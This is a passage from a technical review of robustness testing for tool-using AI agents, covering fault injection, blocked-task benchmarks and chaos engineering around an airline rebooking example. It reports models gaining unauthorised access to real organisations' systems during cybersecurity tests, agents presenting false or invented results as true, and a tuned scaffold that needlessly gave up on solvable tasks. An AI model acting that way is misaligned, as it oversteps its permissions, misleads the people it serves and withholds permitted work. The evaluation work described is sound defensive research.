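where *h*‖ρ means *h* followed by ρ. The continuation may use only the tools, permissions and information that the agent has. He and colleagues keep a record of one such continuation for every case they admit. If they find none, they leave the case out, without concluding that none exists.

Contrary evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concern the same reservation and the same request or state, be unaffected by the fault, and be enough to contradict the false value given what the agent knows. If the agent read K7Q2 before calling `change_reservation`, that reading doesn't count because it can't show whether the change went through, but a reading after the call counts.

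The continuation doesn't have to complete the task, so a fault can meet the requirement even if every attempt to change the reservation fails. The tester therefore still needs a feasibility check or a different definition of success.

SSCBench injects four faults into τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with 30 cases per fault. One is the false success message. The others move a passenger's return date earlier, switch the category of a payment method, or show the wrong option for an ordered item. He et al. ran five models, each only on cases whose clean version it had already solved, for 1,191 faulted runs in total. They count a fault as adopted if the agent treats the false value as true in a message or an action.

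For the false success message, 101 of the 141 runs in the main analysis adopted the fault. In 44 of those 101, the agent eventually saw the unchanged reservation, but only 17 saw it before first using the false report. The other 27 saw it afterwards. So a study that reported 101 cases of agents ignoring contrary evidence would be right about 17. Most of the variation between models comes from whether they looked at the record in time:

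| Model | Runs | Saw the true record before first use | Saw it afterwards | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

In total, 57 runs had the evidence in time, and 17 of them (30%) still adopted the fault. All 84 of the others adopted it. He and colleagues don't treat this difference as proof that earlier evidence prevents the error, since an agent that checks its work may be more careful in other ways too. But a paired experiment supports a link. When they removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that adopted the fault rose from 76 to all 115. The tools could still reveal the truth, so the cases remained fair by the admission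 rule, even though a small change to the interface had led every run to adopt the fault.

In 26 of the 27 cases where the agent looked late, it no longer endorsed the false report at the end of the run. For the airline, correcting the error late is much better than never noticing it, but Ana Sousa may have hung up by then.

A fault can be a poor test even when the agent sees evidence of it in time. The altered return date fell before the departure date given in the same reply, yet agents adopted it in all 149 runs. Perhaps no model compares the two dates. But the contradiction shows only that one of them is wrong, so a stricter tester might also require evidence of which one.

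### People and verifier models

People checking tasks by hand can catch problems that a contract doesn't cover. Testers for *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, verify every group of tasks manually. They confirm that the scorer rejects near misses, such as an unsaved edit, and that at least one working solution exists in each of six test conditions. If a perturbation removes the last solution, they revise or discard the tasks. These checks show that the tasks are solvable, but they don't provide a human success rate to compare with the agents' scores.

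Agreement between independent reviewers can also indicate how clear the rules are. For SSCBench, three people separately labelled 120 faulted runs, and a fourth settled every disagreement. On whether the agent had adopted the fault, the three labellers' agreement was 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But reviewers can agree and still share a mistake. Three European reviewers could all overlook that the date 05/06/2026 is ambiguous. Also, a task that a person can complete may still be impossible with the agent's controls, as with the double-click buttons in StressWeb.

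Verifier models such as the one Xu and colleagues use can read thousands of variants, but there is little evidence about how often they are wrong. Golsefid suggests comparing the model judge with human annotations in future work. SSCBench offers indirect evidence. For that benchmark, He and colleagues asked language models to read finished runs and say whether the agent had adopted the fault. The best-informed version of a simple judge, which was given each fault's definition and the evidence against it, found 83% of the adopted faults but also flagged 16 of the 20 runs it judged in which the agent had not adopted the fault. Approving a variant before a run is a different task, so the error rate may differ, but a judge can evidently mistake the presence of a fault for a failure to handle it.

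Even a few unsolvable variants can make an agent look less robust than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of clean tasks and a perturbation has no effect on it, but mistakes in the edits make 5% of the variants unsolvable. Its perturbed success rate will be 0.95 × 80%, or 76%. This apparent 4-point drop is larger than the average drops Mahmud and colleagues found when they rewrote code repositories. A tester who relies on a verifier model should therefore have people label a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected variants, and publish the error rate for each.

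### When the agent should ask or stop

A contract for moving K7Q2 to 5 June excludes the variant in which every flight that day is full. The airline may still want to test that variant, since real passengers ask for seats on full flights. To keep it, the tester must write a new contract with a different authorised outcome and change the checker to match.

| Variant | Correct act | What the checker needs to confirm |
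|---|---|---|
| The passenger leaves out the date | Ask her, then make the change | The agent asked about the date before changing anything, and K7Q2 ends on the date she gave |
| Every flight on 5 June is full | Explain and stop | No reservation has changed, and the reply gives the right reason |
| The reservation system refuses every change | Report the problem | K7Q2 is still on 3 June, and the reply doesn't claim success |

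Checking the database alone would be useless in the last two rows, because an agent that does nothing leaves the right record.

A tester can show that a task is solvable by finding one working plan, but showing that one of these variants is blocked means ruling out every plan. In the full-flight example, the tester would have to consider whether the agent could upgrade the passenger, put her on a connecting flight or use a waiting list, and whether she would accept any of these.

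In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) built blocked versions of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, and from the shop in τ²-bench. Some lack something essential, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Others have conflicting or underspecified requirements. In a third group, which the researchers call traps, the obstacle appears only after the agent starts work. They kept the solvable originals as controls.

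An agent passes a blocked task if it identifies the real obstacle, doesn't invent a result, formally abandons the task and gives the right reason. Before any changes to the scaffold, an agent using GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks (84.4%) but met all the requirements in only 26 (40.6%). Abandoning a task means writing a particular file, so an agent that explained the problem clearly but didn't write the file would fail. The agent therefore didn't necessarily press on knowingly in the 28 tasks where it identified the obstacle but failed.

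The checker also has to establish whether the agent or the scaffold finished the task. In one condition, the scaffold could inspect the environment and write the file itself. It wrote a correct file in 53 of the 64 tasks, and the agent wrote none of those files. An airline might be happy with that scaffold, but a comparison of models would credit the model with the scaffold's work.

Rewarding agents for stopping can make them give up on tasks they could do. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues used an automated search to improve the scaffold's score on blocked tasks, then tested the resulting scaffold on new shop tasks. The score on blocked tasks stayed at 8 of 32, while success on the solvable versions fell from 19 of 32 to 9. Each figure comes from one run per task, but a fall that large is a good reason to report needless refusals alongside correct ones.

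A single score for stopping correctly would hide large differences between kinds of obstacle. In the shop tasks held out from the search, no version of the scaffold handled any of the 11 traps correctly. Golsefid also made some of the maths problems unanswerable and had a model judge whether each reply recognised this. The four models recognised it on 92–95% of problems with missing information, but three of them did so on only 7–8% of problems with an impossible premise, because they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number.

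## Injecting faults between the agent and its tools

A fault injector is a small program between an agent and its tools that can receive each call and return an error or an altered reply. With it, a tester can make `change_reservation` time out without breaking the airline's reservation system. The agent and the tools stay as they are, so the same injector works with many agents.

### How an injector works

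Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server offers tools and a client in the agent's scaffold calls them using a fixed message format. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built MCP-Injector, which acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real server. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, decides which fault to inject, if any, forwards the call or answers it itself, and writes a log entry.

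In simplified form, an injector for one fault looks like this:

```python
def handle_call(tool, arguments):
    calls[tool] += 1
    fires = tool == TARGET and due(calls[tool])
    if not fires:
        reply = forward(tool, arguments)
    elif BLOCK:
        reply = ERROR_TEXT
    else:
        reply = alter(forward(tool, arguments))
    log(tool, arguments, fires, reply)
    return reply
```

The function `forward` sends the call to the real tool. If `BLOCK` is true, a faulty call never reaches the tool. Otherwise the tool runs, and the injector changes what it returns. The tester chooses five parameters:

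| Parameter | Meaning | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The tool that malfunctions | `change_reservation` |
| Trigger | The call at which the fault can start | The first call |
| Effect | What the agent receives, and whether the tool runs | "Request timed out", and the tool doesn't run |
| Probability | The chance that the fault fires when it can | 1 |
| Persistence | How long the fault lasts | One call |

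Gupta packages settings like these into fault profiles that imitate failures in production.

The function `due` combines the trigger, probability and persistence. For example, a transient fault fires only on the first call, a permanent fault fires on the first call and every later one, and an intermittent fault fires on each call with probability 0.3. Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes the schedule repeatable, but the agent may make different calls on a second run and so encounter different faults.

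### Kinds of fault

| Fault | What the airline agent receives | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | "No reply after 30 seconds" | Find out whether the action happened before repeating it |
| Rate limit | "Too many requests, try again in 20 seconds" | Wait, then repeat the call |
| Truncated data | A flight list that stops in the middle of an entry | Request the list again |
| Stale data | Yesterday's list, with free seats on a flight that is now full | Check the date of the list |
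| Changed schema | An error because the argument `date` is now `new_date` | Read the current tool definition and correct the call |
| Success without effect | "Reservation changed", though K7Q2 is still on 3 June | Read the reservation back |

Timeouts and rate limits come with an error message, but stale data and false success messages look like normal replies. For these silent faults, the tester also has to check that the agent could have discovered the truth, as He and colleagues did with their rule about contrary evidence.

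### A timeout before a write and a timeout after it

Suppose the agent calls `change_reservation` to move K7Q2 from 3 June to 5 June and receives "Request timed out". The agent can't tell from this message whether the injector blocked the call, leaving K7Q2 on 3 June, or let the tool run and then discarded the reply, leaving K7Q2 on 5 June.

| What the agent does next | Timeout before the write | Timeout after the write |
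|---|---|---|
| Repeats the call | Correct | Changes the reservation twice, so Ana Sousa may pay a fee for the second change |
| Tells her the flight has moved | Wrong, because it is still on 3 June | Correct, but only by luck |
| Tells her the change failed | True, but the task is unfinished | Wrong, and she may buy another ticket |
| Reads K7Q2 and repeats the call only if necessary | Correct | Correct |

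If a tester injects timeouts only before writes, an agent that always retries will pass every test. Injecting them after writes as well isn't enough if the checker looks only at the date, because K7Q2 shows 5 June whether the change was made once or twice. The checker also has to look at the fees or count the changes.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured both kinds of failure in a small test system. The actions came from 96 recorded replies that two language models had given to 24 invented cases. Different versions of a scaffold sent these actions to a database, which could add an alert, update a ticket or move a case between states. The database kept its own record of every write, so Xu could compare the actual writes with those the scaffold treated as completed.

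When the reply to a write was lost or late, each of the three simplest scaffolds wrote twice in 66 of 100 trials, which were all the trials with alerts and ticket updates. In the other 34, the scaffold tried to move a case to a new state a second time, and the database rejected the request because the case had already left its old state. An airline could prevent duplicate changes the same way by having `change_reservation` require the date currently on the booking. A second request to move K7Q2 from 3 June would then fail.

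The most complete scaffold gave every action an identifier, and the database ignored any identifier it had already seen. This made the writes idempotent, meaning that repeating one had no further effect. The scaffold made no duplicate writes in the 100 trials. However, ignoring a duplicate doesn't show whether the first attempt worked. Xu kept the identifiers but removed the step in which the scaffold checks the database after a failure. There were still no duplicates, but on Linux the scaffold couldn't determine in any of the 100 trials whether the write had happened. With that step included, it determined this in all 100 trials.

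Xu also tested crashes before a write for the opposite error, in which the scaffold reports success although the write never happened. The complete scaffold made no such error in 200 trials, but its protections cut throughput on Linux from 319 operations per second to 42.

The study is a single-author preprint without peer review. Its 100 trials with lost or late replies reuse only 12 cases and 21 distinct actions, so they aren't 100 independent tests. The simplest scaffolds had no recovery procedure, so some of their failures follow from their design. No language model ran during the trials, so the results don't measure how often an agent would think to read the record back.

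### A fault mix from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues tried to make their mix of faults resemble the problems that people report. They collected discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers and had GPT-4o classify 57,240 of them by type of failure and persistence. About a quarter described a failure. MCP-Injector selects faults in proportion to these counts:

| Fault | What MCP-Injector does | Share |
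|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with random values | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in a few words | 1.4% |

Of this mix, 91.3% is permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. People rarely report an error that went away on the next attempt, so short failures are probably much more common in practice than these shares suggest. Iannillo and colleagues recognise this bias and treat the mix as a stress test. The counts also don't show how often tools fail.

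The experiment had 1,350 runs. Two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, each attempted 25 tasks in three scaffolds, three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with the injector passing everything through, and with the injector adding faults. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 10. The injector alone made no significant difference, but with faults the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23.

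This fall probably reflects how much the tasks depend on tools more than how well agents recover. MCP-Injector selects a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affects every later call to any tool, so in a typical faulty run every call returned an error. One agent reported that a map service was unavailable and offered to try another approach, but scored 0 on every measure. Another converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

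The paper's title also claims that "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to 0.37, which is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. The models also come from one family and scored almost the same without faults, so the tasks were poorly suited to finding a benefit from scale. The evidence about scaffolds is a little stronger. Faults reduced the agents' scores least in LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, though Iannillo and colleagues call this result suggestive because the scaffolds also differed in how many faults they encountered.

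### Three other injectors

The earlier *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) wraps tool calls inside LangChain instead of working at the protocol level. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) uses MCP but changes a single reply and replays the others from a recording. AgentChaos, described in a paper for the 2026 software engineering conference ASE, works on the other side of the scaffold, between it and the language model.

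| Injector | Where it acts | Faulty calls in a run | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Injector | Between the scaffold and the tool servers | Usually all of them | A judge model's score for the answer |
| AgentCheck | Between the scaffold and the tool servers | One | Whether the agent handled the fault properly |
| ChaosLLM | Around tool calls in LangChain | All calls to the faulty tool | Whether the answer is still right |
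| AgentChaos | Between the scaffold and the model | One, the first three, a random 30% or all | Fall in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt |

ChaosLLM tested three models on five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, in 225 runs. When tools replied slowly, the agents waited and answered correctly in all 45 runs, but a limit shorter than the 60 seconds allowed per run would have turned some of these into failures. When a tool returned obvious nonsense, the agents still answered correctly in 37 of 45 runs, usually by ignoring the tool. When it returned a slightly wrong value, they answered correctly in only 20 of 45 runs and gave a wrong answer without warning in 24. The models could often do these simple tasks without tools, so the successes are weaker evidence of robustness.

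AgentCheck has 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve faults. The faults fall into three groups of four: visible tool errors, bad data that looks normal, and attacks such as hidden instructions. To meet the criteria, the agent must handle the fault properly. After a timeout, for example, it must acknowledge the problem and not invent a result.

| Agent configuration | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
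|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini-ZS | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini-ReAct | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every configuration did worst on bad data. In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population, and the injector replaces a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The altered tool reply includes the year, but three of the five configurations presented the old figure as current. The agreement with ChaosLLM makes the weakness more believable, though Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and describe their findings as a hypothesis.

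AgentChaos tests faults in the model's replies rather than in its tools. If a reply is truncated, for example, the next part of the system may carry out half a plan. AgentChaos has 65 fault configurations, covering errors, timeouts, empty or truncated replies, garbled text and the wrong format. MapCoder, one of the systems tested, passes its work through a planner, a coder and a debugger in turn. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of HumanEval's short programming problems that MapCoder solved fell by an average of 48.6 percentage points under faults. Three other systems lost between 18 and 24 points.

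The AgentChaos developers conclude that a system's architecture determines its robustness, and that systems rank the same with all four models they tried. The figures on the project's web page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, support this only for MapCoder, which lost the most performance with every model. The debating system MAD lost more than AutoGen and EvoMAC with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but less than either with GPT-5.2. In systems with several agents, a tester can also interfere with the messages between agents, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) does.

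### Choices that change the result

If a fault can fire at random on any call, agents that make more calls meet more faults. With a 10% chance on each call, an agent that makes three calls meets at least one fault in 27% of runs, and one that makes ten calls meets at least one in 65%. An agent that reads K7Q2 back after every change would therefore look less robust than one that doesn't. MCP-Injector has a similar problem with its permanent faults. Runs in one scaffold met 8.6 faults on average, while runs in the other two met 2.3 and 1.8.

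Choosing a particular call in advance, as AgentCheck does, makes exposure to faults more equal. The choice of call still matters, because an early mistake can affect every later step that depends on it. AgentChaos reports that a single early fault lowered the success rate of pipeline systems by up to 83.87%. The fault may also never occur, as when the tester targets the second call to `search_flights` and the agent searches only once.

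With MCP-Injector, 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition contained no fault, because the agent called no tools or an intermittent fault never fired. These runs averaged 6.93 for task completion, compared with 2.72 for the rest. Excluding the fault-free runs raises the measured loss from 60% to 67%, but it also excludes runs where the agent avoided the fault by working differently, so a tester should report both figures. In ChaosLLM, every agent that answered correctly despite a hanging tool had never called that tool.

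Even a log entry may not be enough to identify a fault. Xu had to discard the first set of lost-reply trials because nothing confirmed which fault had occurred, then ran a second set in which the injector issued receipts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, compared each faulty run with a clean run on the same input and required a visible trace of the fault, such as three identical calls as evidence of a loop. When they delayed tool replies by 15 seconds, the median increase was exactly 15 seconds. When they delayed messages between agents, the measured change ranged from −3 to +26 seconds because the agents' own working time varied so much.

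Injecting a single fault makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but real outages often last longer than one call. How long a fault lasts also determines which remedies seem to work. When Mazumder and Lia gave Llama a wrapper that repeats failed calls, its score on timeouts rose from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. This worked because AgentCheck changes only one reply, so the second call succeeds. In a long outage, the wrapper would only delay the failure. Both transient and permanent faults are therefore needed to test whether an agent retries sensibly and stops when retrying doesn't help.

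Recorded replies are cheap and keep everything except the fault the same. Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios with the same recorded replies and got identical pass or fail results. They infer that any difference between two runs comes from the fault, though they repeated less than a third of their scenarios. A recording has no reply for a call that the clean run didn't contain, and the agent is likely to make such a call after a fault. AgentCheck then sends the agent's calls to the live tools.

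Mixing recorded and live replies is safe for tasks that only read data, but it can create accidental faults in tasks that write data. Suppose the injector replays a recorded success message from `change_reservation`. The call never reaches the database, so if the agent then makes a live call to `get_reservation`, it will find K7Q2 still on 3 June. The tester has accidentally created a success message without effect and may blame the agent for the confusion. For the airline, it is better to run every tool live on the restored copy of the database.

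An agent may also behave differently if a fault looks artificial. MCP-Injector marks its replies with a header so that logging software can recognise them, and a tester has to make sure the scaffold hides the header from the model. In the sample log on AgentChaos's package page, a server error reaches the agent as an ordinary reply with the text "[API ERROR] HTTP 500: Internal Server Error." A scaffold's retry code normally watches for the error status, so it might not react to this text, and the test would then miss the retries that a real error would trigger.

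Where an error message appears also affects how an agent responds. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) left temporary errors in the tool's reply, where agents usually find them, and five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. They then repeated the error in a new user message with a sentence of advice, such as that a retry should succeed. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The advice explains part of the gain, but placement also changed what the models did next when the wording was identical. An injected error should therefore copy the real service's wording and reach the agent by the same route.

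## Chaos experiments on deployed agent systems

The injectors described so far make a tool fail during a benchmark run. Chaos engineering also injects failures into production, the live system that customers use, because no test copy behaves exactly like it. Several companies now recommend chaos engineering to people who run agents, or offer them tools for it.

### The method at Netflix

The video service Netflix ran an internal program called Chaos Monkey, which picked virtual machines at random and shut them down. It ran only in working hours, when engineers could respond, and it pushed them to design services that survive the loss of a machine. Netflix later added monthly exercises called Chaos Kong, which simulate the failure of a whole region of Amazon's cloud. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, an article first printed in 2016, turned these habits into a general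 method with four steps:

1. Define the steady state, a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour.
2. Predict that it will persist in both a control group and an experimental group.
3. Introduce a realistic failure, such as a crashed server, in the experimental group.
4. Try to disprove the prediction by looking for a difference between the groups.

Netflix measured its steady state by the number of videos customers start each second, which follows a predictable daily curve. The engineers preferred this to internal measures such as processor load because it shows whether people can use Netflix. In one of their examples, videos should start from the beginning if the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching breaks. To test this, engineers would fail every request to that service for a small group of users and check that the group starts about as many videos as the control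 group.

The article also has four principles: build the hypothesis around a steady state, vary real-world events, run the experiments in production, and automate them. It mentions limiting the damage by exposing only a subset of users, but as a precaution rather than a principle. The website *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in 2019, lists this as a fifth principle, "Minimize Blast Radius". O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* points out that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a backup power source.

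*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes Netflix's platform for such experiments. In the paper's example, 1% of users get the fault and another 1% serve as the control, and each group has its own small copy of the service under test. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 to 5. All running experiments together can't affect more than 5% of the traffic in any region, and the platform stops an experiment that does too much harm. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data arrived about five minutes late, so the engineers built a faster feed that counts successful and failed video starts every second. The experiments uncovered wrongly set timeouts and services that mattered more to the business than their owners had thought.

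### A steady state for an agent

Shutting down the same server twice usually has the same effect both times, but *Game Days for Agents*, a blog essay on tianpan.co, observes that an agent may respond to the same timeout by retrying on one run, switching tools on the next and inventing the result on the third. One good outcome under an injected fault is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The steady state has to be measured as a rate over many runs, and the control group has to run at the same time as the test group, since the model or the mix of passengers may change over time.

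Choosing the rate is harder than it was for Netflix. Somebody who starts a video has got what they wanted, but an agent can move every passenger to the wrong day while the number of date changes per hour stays steady. Production also has no record of the correct outcomes, because nobody wrote down in advance what each passenger would ask for. The airline can create one by having passengers confirm the new date with a button before the agent acts. A conversation then succeeds if, a few minutes after it ends, the reservation is on the confirmed date, has changed exactly once and carries the right fee, and the agent's last message matches the reservation.

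Counting error alerts would miss too many failures. *When Messages Go Wrong* reports that 20.7% of 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records gave no immediate sign of failure. The share was 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message between agents.

In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues delayed one model call by a second in two systems, on 30 tasks with five runs per condition. In a simple demonstration with two agents, the delay lengthened runs by 1.05 seconds on average. In ChatDev, where a team of agents designs, writes and tests software, the average increase was 48.1 seconds, but the median was only 13.9. They conclude that small delays can grow dramatically in a system with many steps. That may be right, but running time is a noisy measure, and they don't report how much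 fault-free runs differ from one another. A few unusually slow runs could account for much of the 48.1-second average.

### Realistic failures

Basiri, Behnam and colleagues recommend looking at past outages for faults to inject. They cite a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures came from mishandling errors that were not fatal in themselves. For an agent, such errors include a model provider refusing calls for a minute and a renamed tool argument.

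Passing a test with one kind of fault is weak evidence that a system will handle related faults. In one experiment, Netflix made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. Later, an incident occurred in which none of that service's machines appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The experiment had not covered this case because the injector could produce only one type of error at each point. Similarly, an airline that has tested its agent only with timeouts knows little about how the agent handles false success messages.

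### Actions that can't be undone

A Netflix viewer whose video fails to start can press play again. An agent's mistakes may last longer, so where to test depends on what the agent can do:

| Action | Can the airline undo it? | Safe way to test |
|---|---|---|
| Read a reservation | Nothing to undo | Production |
| Change a date | Only while the old seat is unsold | Production, with the old seat held until someone has checked the change |
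| Charge a card | By refund, though the passenger sees the charge | Simulated payment service |
| Send an email | No | Test mailbox that delivers nothing |

*Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly favours experimenting in production, arguing that only real traffic shows how people use a system. Practitioners seem less keen. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the field, found surprisingly few sources that discuss experiments in production. For ordinary software, *REL12-BP04 Test resiliency using chaos engineering*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends trying each fault outside production first, then moving to production where feasible. If the risk to real customers would be too great, testers can send synthetic requests to the production machines instead.

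Instead of testing in production, the airline could use staging, a separate copy of the whole system with invented passengers. It could also send a copy of each real request to a second agent whose changes affect only the staging database. This would test the second agent on real passengers' wording, but passengers reply only to the live agent, so the test is useful only until the two agents say different things. For example, if the second agent asks which flight a passenger prefers and the live agent doesn't, the second agent will get no answer.

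Staging must be isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models' instructions said that they had no internet connection, but a misconfigured environment gave them one, and they mostly assumed that the systems they reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. In the airline example, telling the agent that all the passengers are invented does not prevent real transactions if the staging copy still has a working key to the real payment service.

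Some controls belong in the agent system itself. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends human confirmation for important irreversible actions, hard limits on tool calls, spending and session length, saved snapshots of each session, and an emergency off switch. Rollback is less complete than for servers. Restoring a snapshot puts K7Q2 back on 3 June in the airline's records but doesn't recall the email telling Ana Sousa she was flying on 5 June.

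### One experiment on the airline agent

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent makes 6,000 confirmed date changes during office hours each weekday, and 95% of them succeed by the definition above.

AWS suggests stating the hypothesis as a sentence that names the fault, the safeguard and the metric the safeguard should maintain. The airline writes: "If the reply to the first `change_reservation` call is lost, the agent will read the reservation back before acting again, and its success rate will stay within 4 points of the control group's."

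The injected fault is a false timeout. Once per conversation, the tool moves the reservation, but the injector discards the reply and returns "Request timed out". The main danger is that the agent will repeat the change. Xu's three simpler scaffolds also made duplicate changes after a crash and replay, each in 117 of 200 trials.

In staging, the airline runs 400 test requests with and without the fault. The agent succeeds on 380 without it and 296 with it. In 72 of the 104 failures with the fault, the reservation is on the right date, but the agent changed it twice, so the passenger paid an extra fee. A checker that looked only at the date would have counted 368 successes.

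The airline has no reason to repeat this experiment in production, and AWS advises against running an experiment that the team knows will fail. The airline instead makes `change_reservation` require the date currently on the booking, which blocks the second change. It also adds an instruction to the tool's description to read the reservation after a timeout. On the next staging run, the agent succeeds on 376 of 400 requests, and no reservation changes twice.

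**Share of traffic.** In production, the airline assigns passengers at random when the agent first calls `change_reservation`. One per cent get the fault, and another 1% go through the same injector without it. Assigning them earlier would fill the fault group with conversations in which the agent never calls the tool. The experiment leaves out anyone who departs within three days, because staff might not have time to fix a mistake. Each group gets about 60 conversations a day, or 1,200 in 20 working days.

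The airline's main measurement is the success rate. It also counts double changes, messages that contradict the record, transfers to human staff, and tool calls per conversation. A rise in tool calls, like a rise in processor load at Netflix, may be an early warning even if passengers notice nothing. A member of staff checks every reservation in the fault group on the same day.

**Stop rule.** The experiment stops at once if any reservation in the fault group changes twice, since the new check should make that impossible. It also stops if the fault group has ten more failures than the control group in one day. Each group should have about three a day, so chance would almost never produce such a gap. Netflix needed a similar margin. A single device that kept failing could inflate a group's error count, so Basiri and colleagues substantially raised their stopping threshold for errors. The fault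 also switches off automatically every evening and stays off until somebody renews it.

After 20 days, 1,140 conversations in the control group (95%) and 1,122 in the fault group (93.5%) have succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.4 to 3.4 points, within the 4-point margin, so the airline accepts the hypothesis.

The average could still hide a serious weakness. If group bookings made up 5% of conversations and their success rate fell from 95% to 65% while nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall by 1.5 points. Netflix had the same problem with rare brands of television, which could stop working without visibly changing the total. Its engineers were reluctant to include more of those customers in experiments, because that would have put more of them at risk. The airline can avoid this risk by going back to staging and testing the fault on several hundred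 invented group bookings.

### Repeating the experiment

A chaos experiment's result holds only for the model, scaffold and tool versions tested, so it goes out of date when any of them changes. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, part of its guidance for agent systems, recommends fault experiments at least once a month. Each scenario needs written acceptance criteria: which fallback should take over, how much loss of function is acceptable and how quickly the system should recover. AWS also recommends blocking any release that fails the tests and holding a quarterly "game day", on which the operations team deliberately causes failures and practises its response. The guidance is more cautious than AWS's advice for ordinary software because it keeps the monthly experiments out of production.

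The advice to block releases needs adapting to agents. If a release test has 20 fault cases and the agent handles each correctly 95% of the time, it will pass all 20 in only 36% of attempts. A team that demands a perfect score would block most releases even when the agent has not got worse, and would soon start rerunning the test until it passes. Requiring a minimum success rate over repeated runs avoids this.

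Netflix's experience also suggests that automating chaos experiments takes more work than it seems to. When engineers had to set up their own experiments, only a few teams did so regularly. The central team then generated experiments automatically, but it had to check each apparent weakness by hand, because other teams would have stopped trusting a system that raised false alarms. Experiments on agents will probably raise more false alarms, since agents' runs vary even when nothing is wrong.

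### Frameworks, tools and missing results

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) proposes a chaos engineering framework for multi-agent systems. The paper is a plan for a doctoral project that Owotogbe expects to finish in December 2028. The project has three phases: reviewing literature and tools to identify how such systems fail, building a framework to model and inject those failures, and validating it in case studies, including work with the consultancy Deloitte on auditing. The only result so far is a literature review of chaos engineering in general. The planned experiments will isolate failures in sandboxes, so the project will not start with live systems.

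The software for chaos experiments on agents is further along than the evidence about them. Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents, announced in April (Microsoft, 2026), includes chaos engineering and error budgets, which set how much failure a team will tolerate over a period. The component that provides them, *Agent SRE*, is still a public preview. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can inject tool timeouts, network errors and corrupted replies, as well as refusals and empty answers from the model, without changes to the agent's code. llmmas-otel, a tool from Seyedghorban and colleagues, can aim a fault at a particular agent or phase of work and marks the affected step in the run's log, which makes it easier to align faulty and clean runs.

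Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, has commands that can kill an agent, remove a file that an agent is working on, or simulate a full disk or a model provider's rate limit. Bernstein's *Chaos engineering* advises operators to record the system's normal performance first, inject one fault, and expect to lose no more than one task. The documentation also describes the commands' limits. The command for running out of memory only writes a log entry. The simulated rate limit is a marker file that expires after a set time. It affects only code that checks for the file, so a component that ignores it would pass the test and still fail under a real limit. Nobody can schedule these faults to occur during a customer's run.

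There appear to be no published results from chaos experiments on deployed agents. Gupta describes *ReliabilityBench* as the first systematic use of chaos engineering principles in evaluating agents, but it is a benchmark, not a deployed system. The AWS guidance and Bernstein's documentation include no outcome data. Even Netflix's 2019 paper reports only "several cases" of wrongly set timeouts and does not give the number of weaknesses found or outages prevented. An airline that adopts the method for its agent today would be relying on the reasoning behind it and its record with ordinary software.

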